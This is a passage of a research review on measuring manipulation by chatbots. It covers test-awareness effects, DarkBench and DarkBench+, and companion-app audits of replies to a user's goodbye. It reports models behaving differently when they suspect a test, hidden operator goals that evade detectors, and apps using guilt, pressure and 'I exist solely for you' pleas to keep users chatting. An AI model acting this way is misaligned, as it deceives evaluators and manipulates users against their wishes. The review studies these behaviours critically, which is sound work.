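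- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to take harmful actions.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said that they were being tested.

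These findings are compatible, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Grouping replies by whether the model mentions being tested would then misclassify many replies from models that recognised the test, which would hide a real effect.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that suppressing test awareness made the model more cooperative with harmful system prompts but had limited effects on deception. This is the result most relevant to APE, whose instruction on extreme topics is a harmful system prompt. Models that recognise the test might therefore comply less than they would in real use.

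There is also weak evidence in the other direction. *Cui bono ChatGPT-4o shows non-deceptive strategic persuasion*, a short exploratory project, adapted APE to ask GPT-4o for its opinion on decisions in AI safety research. The model argued for the less cautious option more often when the prompt described a test or a study than when it described real use or gave no context. The project covered 20 topics in a single run, so the difference could easily be noise. If the effect is real, the model may be treating a test as role-play with no consequences.

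APE's standard prompt states that the tested model is in a research study. This could lower the measured rate by making the model more careful, or raise it by giving the model a justification for complying. Results from the shorter prompt used for Gemini 3 Pro can't show which effect occurs, because that prompt removed both the announcement and the added pressure.

Nobody appears to have measured how recognising a test changes the rate of manipulative cues, though some researchers have started to record the information needed. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which has models play the seller in a simulated marketplace scam, codes whether the model suspected that the situation was staged. It codes this separately from mentions of playing a role, because the prompt tells every model that it is playing one. Comparing suspicious and unsuspicious replies would still not show whether suspicion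 changes behaviour, because more blatant scams may produce both more suspicion and more refusals. A better experiment would keep the scenario fixed and change only the signs that it is a test.

### Asking a model to predict its own behaviour

Because results depend on so many settings, it would be convenient to ask a model how it would behave in each. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict this. They measured how often twelve models showed behaviours such as sycophancy and lying under pressure, using nine sets of tasks. They also asked each model to predict how often it would show the behaviour in different situations, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

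| Source of the prediction | Correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

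Models predicted their own behaviour no better than they predicted the behaviour of AI systems in general. Their self-predictions were also biased, with rates for harmful behaviours about 15 percentage points lower than the rates they gave for a generic AI agent. The most capable models did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than the small ones. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions in narrow cases, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model partly learned to describe how it had behaved before the training.

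None of the nine sets of tasks involved counting manipulative cues, but there is no obvious reason why models' self-reports would be more accurate about manipulation. A model's statement that it would never use guilt to persuade someone is very weak evidence that it wouldn't.

Measuring similar models works better than asking, but it can still fail badly. Other models' APE results would probably have predicted which topics Gemini 3 Pro was most willing to argue for, but they would not have predicted how willing it was, since GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored near zero on the clearly harmful claims.

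## Benchmarks that give no instruction to influence

Most of the tests so far gave the model a goal, such as making a sale or changing someone's mind. Some benchmarks instead send the model only a user's message, with no hidden goal, and check the reply for manipulative design. They use the idea of a "dark pattern" from web design, where it means an interface that tricks people into doing something they would not otherwise do, such as one that makes a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel.

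### DarkBench

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the best known of these benchmarks. The researchers defined six dark patterns for chatbots and wrote prompts by hand to draw out each one. They then used language models to generate more prompts in the same style, which they reviewed and sometimes reworded. They sent each of the resulting 660 prompts once to each of 14 models. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) read each prompt with its reply and marked whether the pattern was present.

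The table shows how often replies contained each pattern, for three of the models and on average.

| Category | What the judge looked for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | Makes the chatbot's own company or model look better | 22% | 8% | 31% | 29% |
| User retention | Tries to foster a sense of friendship | 41% | 65% | 95% | 77% |
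| Sycophancy | Is even slightly untruthful to reinforce the user's views | 3% | 23% | 26% | 13% |
| Anthropomorphism | Suggests that it is a person, or anything other than a chatbot | 1% | 76% | 66% | 35% |
| Harmful generation | Produces harmful or dangerous content | 32% | 85% | 85% | 55% |
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text when rephrasing or summarising it | 84% | 77% | 62% | 79% |
| Average | | 30% | 56% | 61% | 48% |

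(One chart in the paper puts Mixtral's sycophancy at 6%, but only the 23% is consistent with its average of 56%.)

The averages obscure differences between individual behaviours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average of the 14 models, but it changed the meaning of users' texts more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tied for the highest average.

These rates were measured with GPT-4o as the judge. For the same replies, the average was 43% with Gemini as the judge and 32% with Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was 30%, 25% or 16%, depending on the judge. The three models in the table ranked in the same order under all three judges, so the ranking depends less on the choice of judge than the rates do.

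Three people also coded 1,680 examples. Kran and colleagues don't report how often these people found a dark pattern, but one can estimate it from the agreement statistics. GPT-4o and the human coders gave the same label 86% of the time. Where at least one of them marked a pattern, both did so in 71% of cases. If $x$ is the share of replies that both marked, then

$$\frac{x}{x+0.14}=0.71, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x\approx 0.34$$

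GPT-4o also marked 96% of the cases that people marked, so people marked about $0.34/0.96$, or 36%. The same calculation with the other two judges gives 34% and 35%. The average rate by human coding was therefore probably about 35% rather than 48%. The gap is widest for sneaking, where the same method gives about 52% instead of 79%. For brand bias, it gives 14% instead of 29%.

### Messages that invite the behaviour

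One of the user retention prompts begins "could you talk to me everyday?" The user explains that they want someone nice to talk to and that the chatbot seems friendly. Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted to chat every day, which the paper gives as an example of the dark pattern. Claude 3 Opus replied that it enjoyed such conversations but could not commit to daily ones. Because the judge counts the friendship the user asked for as user retention, a model can avoid that label only by turning down at least part of the request.

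A harmful generation prompt asks for a persuasive essay, in the voice of a hypothetical doctor, on why starvation diets are healthy. Mistral 7B wrote the essay and Claude 3 Opus refused. Writing it may well be wrong, but the model did not steer the user, who chose both the claim and the format. This case is more like the direct requests to persuade in the previous section than like a chatbot manipulating its user.

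Kran and colleagues call their prompts adversarial and write that dark patterns under such prompting are "expected behavior". The 48% is therefore a rate among messages written to produce dark patterns. How often users would encounter dark patterns depends on how often they send such messages. If one message in fifty asked for companionship, and a model answered 77% of those in a way that counts as user retention, the pattern would appear in about 1.5% of its replies. DeepMind measured a similarly low rate, 1.9%, in its neutral condition, using a different list of tactics.

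The objection applies less to sneaking prompts and some brand bias prompts, which ask for the opposite of the dark pattern. One sneaking prompt asks the model to rephrase the claim that electric cars are impractical and "maintain the original meaning", so a model that softens the claim goes against the user's instruction. Some brand bias prompts ask for a balanced assessment. These two categories are also the hardest to code. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human coders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.42 for sneaking and 0.44 for brand bias, compared with 0.96 for harmful generation.

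People do send messages like the other prompts, so it would also be a mistake to dismiss those as artificial. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) started with 698 Reddit posts about AI companions and chose 53 with detailed personal accounts. From these they derived 31 kinds of behaviour, such as confiding grief or declaring love, and had three language models write prompts for each, 368 in all. The four systems they tested, including o3-mini and a Claude 4 model, encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. The posts show that such messages occur but not how often, because the researchers searched for such posts.

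INTIMA also improves on DarkBench's coding by recording how a reply sets limits, for instance by pointing the user to other people or a professional. One prompt tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands the user. Claude thanked the user warmly and then encouraged them to nurture their human relationships. A yes-or-no code for fostering friendship could not record both parts of that reply.

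### DarkBench+

Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DarkBench+*, extended the benchmark to 2,088 items in Chinese and English and tested nearly 40 models, most of them from 2025. (This is a different team from the one behind PersuSafety.) They kept the six categories and added four:

- *Asymmetry abuse*: exploiting a user's stated lack of knowledge to recommend something that benefits the developer or a third party.
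- *Substantive evasion*: dodging a difficult question while appearing to answer it.
- *Credibility hijacking*: presenting the model's reasoning so that users overestimate how reliable the answer is.
- *Sophistry*: using fallacies or selective evidence in the reasoning.

The last two apply only to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Three LLM judges coded each reply by majority vote.

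The average rate was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on had the lowest rates (17.9% and 11.7%), while Google's open model Gemma 3 27B had the highest (37.1% and 43.6%). User retention was again very common, at over 70% in both languages. Anthropomorphism almost disappeared, at 4.2% and 2.1%.

Results for the models in both benchmarks suggest that the fall from 48% to under 30% does not reflect progress. Llama 3 70B averaged 61% on DarkBench and 30% on the English half of DarkBench+. The DarkBench+ average rises only to 32% when limited to the six shared categories, and the model's rate for anthropomorphism fell from 60% to zero. An open model like this does not change after release, so the new prompts, judges or counting rules must explain most of the difference.

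Under one of those rules, Liu, Jing and colleagues excluded replies in which a model refused for safety reasons. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and writes something harmful in response to 5 of the other 10. Its rate of harmful replies would be 5% if refusals counted as harmless and 50% if they were excluded. The rule could therefore give a cautious model as bad a score as a careless one, at least for harmful generation.

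Liu, Jing and colleagues conclude that models show more dark patterns in the language that was scarcer in their training data. Some of their results fit. Qwen3 235B, a Chinese model, had a user retention rate of 87% in Chinese and 96% in English. But only 10 of the 19 results for Chinese developers' models had a higher average in English, about what chance would give. They also describe Claude models as consistent across languages, although Claude Opus 4's rate was about a third lower in English than in Chinese, one of the larger gaps in the study. That gap fits their conclusion if Claude's training data was mostly English, but the Gemma models, also from an American company, had higher rates in English.

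Even a clear difference between languages would be hard to interpret, because it could come from the tested model, the translation or judges being stricter in one language. The researchers wrote the prompts in Chinese and had GPT-4o translate them, with human proofreading, and they gave the judges instructions in the language of each item.

Four models were tested both with and without reasoning. The paper reports that reasoning gave no consistent improvement, but the average was 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points lower with reasoning for all four models in both languages. This is weak evidence for a small benefit, because the differences are small and each model gave only one reply per prompt. Reasoning effort made a far bigger difference to Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate in APE.

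Ten models averaged about 27% on the two categories for reasoning models. Credibility hijacking rates ranged from about 5% for Tencent's Hunyuan-T1 to over 50% for GLM-Z1 32B. Liu, Jing and colleagues suggest that reasoning may give models new ways to manipulate. Their data can't show this, because no model without reasoning took a comparable test. The sophistry code also requires a judge to tell a deliberate fallacy from an ordinary mistake, and bad logic in a chain of thought may only reflect weak reasoning ability.

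### Whether the categories measure manipulation

Some of the categories fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation reasonably well. A sycophantic reply misrepresents the facts to please the user, and a distorted summary misrepresents a text. Asymmetry abuse exploits a weakness in the user's position almost by definition. Substantive evasion fits less clearly, since a vague answer does not necessarily mislead anyone.

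Whether a model shows brand bias by favouring its developer's product depends partly on whether the praise is accurate. GPT-4 had the highest brand bias rate of the 14 models in DarkBench, at 64%. One prompt asks which single AI model is the most advanced, and in early 2024 "GPT-4" was arguably an accurate answer. Mistral 7B, a small model that was not a plausible answer, had a rate of 1%. Counting replies can't establish why a model gives them, although Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, point out that such patterns can emerge from training without anyone intending to deceive.

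Anthropomorphism and harmful generation are the hardest to defend counting as manipulation, and Kran and colleagues justify each separately. For anthropomorphism, they cite research that human-like features make people trust a chatbot more and follow its recommendations more readily. They accept that these features can also comfort lonely users, but argue that an illusion of empathy can mislead people about what the chatbot is and create excessive loyalty. They argue that harmful generation poses a direct risk and has no benefits.

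The argument about anthropomorphism works for some replies, since a chatbot that invents a childhood to win a user's trust is deceiving them. But in response to another prompt, about the model's "go-to method for handling stress", the answer "deep breathing" probably does not impair the judgement of someone who knows they are talking to a program. The argument about harmful generation is a good reason to measure it, but not to call it manipulation, because instructions for a crime can be entirely accurate and not impair the reader's reasoning.

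These two categories change the results a good deal. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average on DarkBench rises from 30% to 38% and Mixtral's falls from 56% to 43%, so the gap between them shrinks from 26 points to about 6. Claude 3 Haiku is 20 points better than Mixtral on the full benchmark but very slightly worse without the two categories. Gemini 1.5 Flash replaces GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B as the model with the highest average. Much of the difference between the models on the full benchmark came from how often they played a person or wrote harmful text on request.

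The mismatch arises partly because the concept of dark patterns covers more than manipulation. Joshi and colleagues, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, list 37 dark patterns for chatbots. Some, such as default data sharing and obstacles to deleting an account, are features of the product rather than of the model's text. They use the term more broadly than consumer law does, and they note that some users may welcome an emotionally expressive chatbot.

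Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people, all under 30, eleven pairs of replies. Each pair had one reply with a dark pattern and one without. Participants readily noticed bias and invasions of privacy but often took flattery and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour. Most resisted the patterns they saw as deceptive, while a smaller group accepted or preferred some of them as comforting, convenient or entertaining. Shi and colleagues criticise DarkBench for leaving out the user's side of the interaction and for lacking a formal definition. However, a user's preference does not settle whether a reply is manipulative, because flattery can cloud the judgement of someone who enjoys it.

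DarkBench also excludes fake urgency, fake scarcity and "confirmshaming" (making people feel bad about declining), which Kran and colleagues considered either rare in chatbots or hard to measure. DeepMind's eight cues, by contrast, cover this kind of pressure. A model could therefore do well on DarkBench and still use guilt and false deadlines whenever an operator gave it something to sell. DarkBench would not detect these tactics even if the model used them without being given a goal, unless the reply also fell into one of its six categories.

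## Audits of deployed chatbots

DarkBench tests a model on its own, but people use finished products. A companion app, for instance, combines a language model with a system prompt, a character to play, perhaps extra training, and an interface that sends notifications and sells subscriptions. Researchers who audit an app from outside test it with the instructions it runs on for ordinary users, but they can't see those instructions or change one while holding the rest fixed. They can therefore measure how often the whole product behaves manipulatively, but they can't tell which part is responsible.

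### Saying goodbye to six companion apps

In August 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues published an audit of how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They ran 200 conversations on each of six apps, with a GPT model writing the user's side for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a farewell picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. Two of them coded each reply for six tactics, which they had defined after reading the replies.

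| App | How they started each conversation | Replies with a tactic (of 200) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Random popular character | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Random popular character | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | New profile | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | Random popular character | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | Automated, through an API | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | Automated, through an API | 0 | 0% |

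(An API is a channel that lets one program use another directly.)

With 200 conversations per app, sampling error is at most about seven percentage points either way. PolyBuzz and Talkie are therefore indistinguishable, but both are clearly worse than Chai. Flourish's true rate could be as high as about 2%.

The two coders agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha between 0.91 and 1 for every app, far higher than the 0.47 for tactic labels in the PUPPET study. Replies to a goodbye are short, and a plain "take care" is easy to tell from a plea to stay. But the coders had also built the categories from these same replies, so their agreement doesn't show that other coders would label them the same way.

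The apps' replies were real, but the farewells were scripted and no human user took part. The objections to simulated users therefore apply here too, though less strongly, because a simulated user has little room to behave oddly when saying goodbye. Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* nevertheless describes the data as 1,200 "real farewells", a phrase from the paper's abstract.

### One audit, several headline figures

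De Freitas and colleagues give the average rate as 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies), which excludes Flourish. The average across all six apps is 31.2% (374 of 1,200). Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, rounds 37.4% to "nearly 40%" and names the five apps it covers. But Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) discusses six platforms and gives the rate as 37%, so most readers would assume the figure covers all six.

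Both averages are defensible, but they measure different things. The 37.4% average covers only the apps that used the tactics at all, so it excludes the one app whose result would have lowered it. That exclusion would be easier to justify if the researchers had decided before seeing the results that a wellness app belonged in a separate group. Neither average is weighted by each app's number of users, so neither estimates what a typical user would experience.

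Futurism reports 43%, the figure in the abstract of the paper's first version. Excluding Chai as well as Flourish from the published counts also gives 43% (347 of 800), though that may be a coincidence.

The table shows each tactic's share of the 374 manipulative replies, a different denominator from those used for the earlier rates. The shares add up to 107% because some replies used more than one tactic. The last column comes from a later experiment, described below.

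| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies | Messages people sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts it ("I exist solely for you") | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer ("Why? Are you going somewhere?") | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at a reward for staying, such as a selfie | 15.5% | 3.60 |
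| Restraint | Acts as if the user needs its permission to leave | 13.4% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as though the user had not sent it | 3.2% | Not tested |

In the Center for Democracy & Technology's study of dark patterns, Joshi and colleagues write that "21 percent of the responses" implied emotional neglect. That figure is a share of the manipulative replies to a goodbye, though most readers would take it as a share of all replies. The share of all replies is 7.9% across five apps or 6.6% across six.

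### Why a goodbye is an elicitation condition

De Freitas told Karpas that the team chose to study goodbyes because they clearly show that the user wants to leave. He also told the Harvard Gazette that a goodbye is a "voluntary signal" that is tempting to act on when an app earns money from engagement. The audit therefore tested the apps when the incentive to manipulate was unusually strong. Its rates apply only to replies to a goodbye, not to the rest of the conversation.

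How much this matters to users depends on how often they say goodbye. In the conversation datasets De Freitas and colleagues examined, about 11% to 20% of users did so explicitly. If the same share of conversations ended with a goodbye, and 37.4% of those goodbyes drew a manipulative reply, as in the audit, about 4% to 7% of all conversations would end in one. After longer conversations, users on some apps said goodbye more than half the time. At the same rate, nearly one in five of those conversations would end in a manipulative reply. But the audit covered only conversations of four exchanges, so how the apps behave after longer ones is unknown.

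A goodbye has one clear advantage as a test message over DarkBench's user-retention prompts, some of which ask the chatbot for friendship. People ordinarily say goodbye, and a user who does so is asking only to leave. A chatbot that pleads with the user to stay is therefore going against the user's wishes, even though it could always give a harmless reply.

Some of the codes are debatable. The most common tactic, "premature exit", includes lines such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say at a party. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition would count such a line as manipulative only if it were likely to impair the user's decision. Without this category, 246 to 273 replies would still count as manipulative, depending on how many premature-exit replies also used another tactic, and the five-app average would be 25% to 27%.

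### How people respond

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then send a farewell. The companion replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. After a neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After a hint that they might miss something, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The widely quoted claim that the tactics increase engagement "up to 14x" comes from this experiment, though the increase in time was only 82 seconds.

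All five tactics had a significant effect, but much of the extra engagement was unwilling. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint, and anger explained part of the increase in messages after every tactic. Guilt explained none of the increase, though people may feel little guilt towards a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier.

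Again, how often the apps used a tactic did not match how well it worked. Premature exit was the most common tactic and one of the two weakest. The hint was by far the strongest, but it appeared in fewer than one in six manipulative replies. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges, and they rated every tactic as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Restraint and emotional neglect also made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, but the hint did not. Companies that respond only to complaints would therefore have little reason to remove the most effective tactic.

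### The Center for Democracy & Technology study

Joshi and colleagues cover more products than the Harvard audit, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI, Replika and Character.AI, but they did not measure how often dark patterns occur. They collected patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for an example of each. Some examples come from news reports and others from a few prompts they tried themselves. They describe these as demonstrations of how a pattern can appear, which other researchers may not be able to reproduce. Their figures on goodbyes come from De Freitas and colleagues.

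Some of the study's examples are clearer cases of manipulation than others. When a tester offered to tell Meta AI a secret and asked it to promise not to tell, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although the company can use such chats. This false assurance could lead someone to disclose more than they otherwise would. ChatGPT and Claude asked for room dimensions after a question about furniture. The study classifies this as drawing out personal data, while accepting that such questions can be helpful. As with PUPPET's tactics, a count based on the study's list of patterns would include many harmless replies.

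A few of the 37 patterns have no example. Joshi and colleagues write that they have no evidence of companies targeting ads at users when they are vulnerable, and that no one has yet observed a chatbot demanding payment to avoid a loss, such as the deletion of the chatbot's memories. Luria, one of the researchers, said in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* that dark patterns "aren't just common" but shape the use of all major chatbots. The claim that they are common therefore went beyond what the study measured.

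The study is more useful for showing that tests of a model's text leave out the chatbot's interface. In 2025, for example, OpenAI added a pop-up to ChatGPT that suggests a break after a long session. Its prominent button is labelled "Keep chatting", while the way out is a plain line of text, "This was helpful".

404 Media, Karpas and Harvard Gazette quote no response from the companies to either study. 404 Media does quote an earlier OpenAI statement that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If safeguards against manipulation also become less reliable, audits that stop after a few messages will miss some manipulation.

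### A later audit of companion apps

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the whole product more systematically. In November 2025, they recorded scripted sessions on Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, from creating an account to buying and cancelling a subscription. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it would send. Two researchers independently annotated most of each recording.

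The audit found 87 cases of misleading or missing information, 100 of skewed choices (such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X") and 89 other dark patterns. All five apps nudged users to return regularly, for instance by sending notifications or expressing worry after an absence.

Replika had 26 cases of misleading or missing information and Linky had 14, but these counts can't be converted to rates because nobody counted how many screens or messages each app showed. Replika's count may be higher because there was more material to annotate.

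Rauh and colleagues also told each app's character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied "Wait, please don't go!" and said that it would miss the user deeply. Replika's asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats. A cancellation message is a stronger trigger than an ordinary goodbye, because the company stands to lose a customer, but the researchers sent it only once per app and stress that it was not a systematic test. A single reply can show that a behaviour occurs, but it does not reliably rule it out. If an app manipulated in 31% of its replies, as Replika did in the Harvard audit, a single-message test would miss the behaviour 69% of the time.

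### Why the cause stays hidden

Several things could make a companion app plead with a departing user. Its system prompt might tell it to prolong conversations, as some of CogManip's prompts did. Its developer might have trained it on data about what keeps people chatting. The character might have been written to be possessive, either by the developer or, on some platforms, by a user. Or the model might be imitating goodbyes in its training data without anyone intending it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open which of these is the cause. Asked whether companies know about such effects, the interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app* (2025) answered "We cannot know for sure", although companies often optimise their apps for engagement.

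De Freitas and colleagues see Flourish's rate of zero as support for the idea that an app's purpose affects its behaviour. The result shows that a companion app need not manipulate users when they say goodbye, but it is weak evidence about the reason, because Flourish is a single app and may differ from the others in its model, prompt and training as well as its purpose. The two apps with the lowest rates were also the two the researchers accessed through an API. If an API serves a different prompt or model from the app, the method of access could explain part of the gap between apps.

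Separating the model's contribution from the interface's can be difficult. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 cases in which an app presented its character as human-like, and in 20 of them they couldn't tell how much of the presentation came from the model's text and how much from the app's design.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider can infer from a conversation. They asked 15 models for advice on everyday choices, such as whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. They first recorded which option each model recommended when it had no goal, then put the other option in the system prompt as the operator's goal. Because they wrote the prompts, they knew which replies came from a model with a goal, and could check whether a detector that saw only the conversation could identify them.

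Detectors trained on openly stated goals recognised the manipulation itself fairly well. Jiang and colleagues looked for replies that used a customer's disclosed situation, such as money trouble, as a reason to take the promoted option. The detectors scored about 90% at separating these replies from other sales talk, even when the system prompt told the model to hide its goal. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random manipulative reply above a random example of other sales talk, so guessing would score 50%.

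Tracing a push to the operator was much harder. On models they had not seen in training, the detectors scored 94% when the prompt stated the goal without asking the model to hide it, and 53% when it told the model to hide it. Two people who tried 50 of the hidden-goal cases were right 56% and 66% of the time.

Models sometimes push an option without being told to. The nine open models in the study pushed the option they did not normally recommend in 13.9% of replies when given no goal, and in 26.2% when given a hidden one. If one shopping assistant in ten had a hidden goal and these rates held, about 83% of the pushes an auditor found would come from assistants without one.

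Attribution may be possible. When Jiang and colleagues included hidden-goal replies in the training data, the detectors' score on unseen models rose from 53% to 84%. But a detector trained on one way of hiding a goal can fail on another. The detectors trained on openly stated goals scored 88% when the model posed as a caring friend and 48% when it gave only plain facts. The tests also used single replies to invented customers. An auditor with thousands of replies from one product could look for a consistent lean towards one option, though training could also produce such a lean.

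Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals. An auditor could then look the goal up instead of guessing it, if the operator had registered it honestly. For a companion app, the register would also have to cover the developer's training objectives, because an app trained to maximise the time people spend on it may discourage them from leaving even without an instruction to do so.
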